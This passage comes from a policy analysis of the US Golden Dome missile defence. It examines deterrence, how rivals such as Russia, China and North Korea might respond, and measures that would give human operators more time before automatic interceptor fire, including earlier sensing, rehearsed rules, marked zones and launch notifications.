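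### What rivals might do

Supporters expect a fast defence to discourage attacks. Obering (2026), a former head of the Missile Defense Agency, argues in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* that hundreds or even thousands more people would have died in the Middle East war without missile defences. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that defences give leaders time and options in a crisis.

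How much a defence deters depends on what the attacker needs to hit. Suppose an attacker fires one missile at each of three command posts, and the defence stops each missile half the time. If the attacker needs to destroy all three posts, the attack succeeds only one time in eight. If the attacker fires at three cities instead and needs to hit only one, it succeeds seven times in eight. A defence like this is therefore much better at deterring a surprise strike on a country's leaders than a threat to its cities.

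The attacker also has to believe that the defence will respond even if the President cannot be reached. The National Academies concluded that a commander of boost-phase weapons would need authorisation to launch as soon as a threatening missile is detected. That commander could be a person, so a machine would add to deterrence only where a person could not act in time.

Some supporters of missile defence doubt that it deters much by itself. A speaker in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space* (2025) said that defence was meant to reduce losses and buy time, and that even a perfect defence "just gets you back to even". The speaker wanted to pair it with long-range conventional weapons. A rival might find that combination more threatening than either one alone.

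Rivals can respond cheaply. The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and that the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much on interceptors to match it. Cheaper launches could reduce that ratio by a factor of ten or more, but the attacker would still spend less.

Rivals could also build missiles that burn for less time. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that a solid-fuel missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 per cent heavier. Another study put the burn time at 60 seconds, with a payload loss of less than 20 per cent. Removing human approval might save the United States 30 seconds, but if a rival replaced a missile that burns for 170 seconds with one that burns for 100, the defence would still have 40 seconds less than before.

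A more serious worry is that a rival might launch earlier in a crisis. Suppose it has 100 missiles and the American defence can stop ten. If the rival fires them all, 90 get through. If an American first strike destroys 90 on the ground, the defence can stop the ten that are left. The rival therefore has a strong reason to fire before the United States can strike. This is an objection to the interceptors more than to automatic fire, because requiring human approval of each intercept would do little to reassure the rival. A government that planned a first strike would have officers at their consoles ready to give that approval.

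The record so far supports that distinction. The American Physical Society reports that Russia announced new weapons to counter American defences, including a glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and that China appears to be building hundreds of missile silos. Both happened while the United States had only 44 ground-based interceptors at home, which fire on human orders. Russia and China may have wanted some of these weapons anyway. The Space Review's *Golden Dome dilemma* argues that interceptors in orbit may cause more escalation than deterrence, but it is also sceptical of Russia and China's joint complaint about them, given both countries' own activities in space.

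Stein and colleagues consider some responses, such as extra missiles and shorter burn times, fairly harmless to stability. They worry more about lasers that blind satellites, explosive mines in orbit and what American officials have described as a Russian programme to put a nuclear weapon in space. Russia has already deployed lasers with several of its mobile missile divisions to blind satellites that might find the missiles. If a laser blinded an American warning satellite during a crisis, officers might take this for the start of an attack and switch to automatic mode, even though the Russians meant only to hide their missiles.

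Secrecy about Golden Dome makes such misreadings more likely. *Les fausses promesses du Golden Dome* (Wohrer and Fayet, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports experts' complaints that official silence encourages speculation and even disinformation among allies and adversaries. The Pentagon could say publicly which kinds of rocket the system will not engage without revealing how its sensors work.

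### Ways to buy time

The United States and its allies have several ways to give a person more time or to make the time they have more useful. The figures below come from the earlier examples.

| Measure | Time gained | Price | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sensing | More than 3 minutes for a ship facing a fast sea-skimmer; perhaps 15 seconds in the boost phase | Aircraft and satellites, which an enemy can attack | Ships and bases abroad |
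| Rules rehearsed in advance | The length of a call to headquarters, perhaps a minute | Regular exercises, and errors in cases nobody foresaw | Every setting, above all the boost phase |
| Group approval | About 190 seconds of an officer's time in a raid of 20 | No check on individual tracks | Ships and bases under large raids |
| Automatic fire only in marked zones | About 10 seconds per shot inside the zone | Closed airspace | Ships at sea and remote bases |
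| Protected or dispersed targets | None, but waiting costs less | Construction and spare sites | Bases and command posts |
| Launch notifications | Up to 30 seconds of classification | Little money, but an attacker could abuse them | Interceptors in orbit |
| Limits on hypersonic weapons | Up to 9 minutes of radar warning | Giving up some of one's own weapons | Countries without infrared satellites |

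#### Earlier sensing

Better sensors add time without taking authority from anyone, but in the boost phase a government may prefer to use that time to fire earlier and buy fewer interceptors. Stein and colleagues cite an argument that improved satellites could cut the time before an interceptor fires from 45 seconds to 30. Against four fast-burning North Korean missiles, this would reduce the number of interceptors needed from about 9,100 to 5,600 and save $15 billion, even at the very low price per interceptor that they use. If the government instead gave a person those 15 seconds to decide whether to fire, it would have to buy all 9,100.

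Extra seconds require fewer additional interceptors when the missiles burn for longer. For a field of Russia's liquid-fuelled Sarmat missiles, the same 15 seconds would require only about 10 per cent more interceptors. But that estimate includes intercepts up to 100 seconds after the motors stop, by which time most of the warheads could have separated.

*Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026) proposes launching the interceptor before the missile's exact path is known and correcting its course in flight. The aim is to extend the interceptor's reach, but the same design might also let an officer examine the evidence during the flight and, if the radio link works, steer the interceptor away from a satellite launcher. Each false alarm would still use up an interceptor, and the other country might see the launch and expect a hit.

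The government could gain far more time by skipping a boost-phase layer and engaging warheads later. General Guetlein has said that the Pentagon has other options if such a layer proves unaffordable, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*.

#### Rehearsed rules and group approval

Writing rules in advance lets people decide when to fire while they still have time to argue about it, and exercises let crews look for cases the rules don't cover. For interceptors in orbit, the rules may be the only human decision about a particular kind of target, so the people who write them need the authority to approve a real shot.

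Group approval is more useful once an attack is under way, because the officer can see the raid. Combining it with a rehearsed rule, such as one that excludes anything slower than a missile, would make the group less likely to include a friendly aircraft, without taking more of the officer's time.

#### Marked zones

A commander can close a block of airspace to friendly and civilian aircraft and allow automatic fire only inside it. This makes a crowded sky more like the open sea, where a mistaken shot does little harm. A warning ring around the zone reduces the risk further. An airliner at 0.25 kilometres per second takes a minute to cross a ring 15 kilometres wide, long enough for a radio call, while a missile at 1 kilometre per second takes 15 seconds.

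The zone works only if everyone stays out of it. A damaged fighter may have to fly straight home through it, and an airliner may never receive the warning. Closing the sky around a city also means closing its airports, which a government might do for a few hours but not for months. For a system in orbit, the equivalent would be a list of launch sites it may not fire at, but an attacker could put a missile on one of them.

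#### Protected and dispersed targets

Shelters and spare bases reduce the harm a missile does, and therefore the pressure to fire at a doubtful track. If an air force spreads 40 aircraft over four bases, a salvo that would have destroyed all 40 at a single base destroys only ten. A commander can then risk waiting for better identification. Political leaders could also take longer to decide on retaliation if they had several command posts, so that no single hit could remove them.

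This works well against conventional missiles aimed at military targets. It can do little to protect a city facing a nuclear warhead, the case in which the unequal-costs argument is strongest.

#### Launch notifications

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and planned impact areas. More than 100 countries have since signed the Hague Code of Conduct, which asks for notice of satellite launches as well. China has not signed the code, but in September 2024 it gave the United States notice before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

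A launch notice could save a boost-phase defence much of the 30 seconds that Lamb allows for classification. If a rocket's launch site, time and direction match the notice, the system could hold fire unless the rocket leaves its planned path. The notices would have to go directly to the fire-control software, because in 1995 Norway's warning never reached the people who needed it.

An attacker could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead. The exemption would cover only one rocket, so a mass attack would not match the notice, and the ground-based interceptors would still have a chance to stop the single missile's warhead later.

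#### Limits on hypersonic weapons

Governments could also limit the weapons that shorten warning. In the earlier example, a ban on gliders would preserve about nine minutes of warning for a country that relies on surface radars. The United States would gain less because it has infrared satellites.

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, is a limited precedent for restricting hypersonic weapons. It covered Russia's Avangard glider because an intercontinental missile carries it. A ban on flight tests would be easier to check than a ban on possession, since satellites can detect the launches. But the United States, Russia and China have all invested heavily in these weapons, and each would want the others to give up the ones it fears most. A limit on hypersonic weapons also wouldn't help a ship that faces supersonic sea-skimming missiles, or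 give a boost-phase defence more time against an ordinary ballistic missile.
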